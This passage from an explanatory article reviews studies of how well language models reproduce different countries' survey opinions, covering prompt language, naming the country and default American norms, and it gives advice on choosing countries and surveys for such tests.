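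Naming the country also produced caricatures of its people's views. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8 per cent to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave 73.9 per cent. About 31 per cent of survey respondents in both Russia and the United States chose that answer.

Wang measured how much a simulation's success depends on naming the country in the prompt. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between Qwen's country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and more personal details brought no consistent improvement. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results ranked countries about as well as the model and came closer to the real averages on 41 of the 42 questions. Wang tested two small models, so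 larger ones may beat this baseline, but few studies make this comparison.

To separate the two effects, a researcher has to test them in combination, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) does by using Chinese and English prompts, each with a Chinese identity, an American identity or none. The everyday norms study tested four societies in each of four languages. The models' estimates varied more between societies in the other languages than in English, but they matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. In a larger test of 16 societies, using the local language raised the average correlation with the survey by 0.04 to 0.12.

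Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia was the cleanest test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

Evidence from Asia also suggests that using the local language helps only modestly. When Shankar and colleagues switched from English to Sinhala for Sri Lanka, Gemma 3's Jensen–Shannon score fell from 0.47 to 0.32, where lower is better. Its Hellinger distance, another measure, fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. The researchers report improvements for the three pairs of models and countries they list, but they write in their discussion that gaps sometimes widen in local languages.

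When an English prompt names no country, the models in the everyday norms study also seem to default to American norms, but as the models represent them, which differs from what Americans told the survey. Three of the four models gave default ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second closest match. But when the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their survey answers were to these default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

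A model also doesn't necessarily fit the country where its developer is based. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tests one model each from the United States, Poland and China, and none fits its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, had its worst result on the Chinese public. It was also the smallest of the three, so the study can't separate the effect of origin from that of size.

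### Choosing a few countries and surveys

A researcher who can study only a few countries should choose ones that differ widely from each other. In Libovický's data, Germany and Iran were more than seven times as far apart as the United States and Britain, so adding Britain to an American study tests little beyond the American result.

Language and opinion should not vary together in the selection. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) picks 20 countries whose main languages are mostly spoken only there, which makes language a clear cue but leaves its effect tangled up with the country's. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gives scores for individualism based on the World Values Survey, and these suggest a better set of four:

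| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the United States in individualism** | United States (3.52) | Germany (3.38) |
| **Far from the United States in individualism** | Nigeria (1.94) | China (2.55) |

Suppose the researcher asks the model questions about individualism in each country's language without naming the country. If the model's answers match survey responses from the United States and Germany well but those from Nigeria and China badly, language is unlikely to be the main reason. If they match responses from the United States and Nigeria, the two English-speaking countries, better than those from Germany and China, language probably matters. Nigeria is especially informative because it gets the same English prompt as the United States, so the model's answers can't match both countries where their survey responses differ.

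If there is money for a second survey, it makes sense to run the comparison again in a country that the first survey already covers. Germany, for example, is in both the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. If the model's gap from Germans differs greatly between the two surveys, a similar difference between its gaps for Germany and Nigeria on one survey may be weak evidence about the countries. If the German data came from one survey and the Nigerian data from the other, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the countries or the surveys.

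The questions should be the same in every country, using the wording that respondents heard and labels on both ends of the scale. About 1,000 respondents per country is enough to detect a 10-point gap in the national figures, but not to compare small groups within each country. If the budget can't cover all of this, testing three countries with original questionnaires and several prompts each is more useful than testing thirty with machine translations and one prompt.
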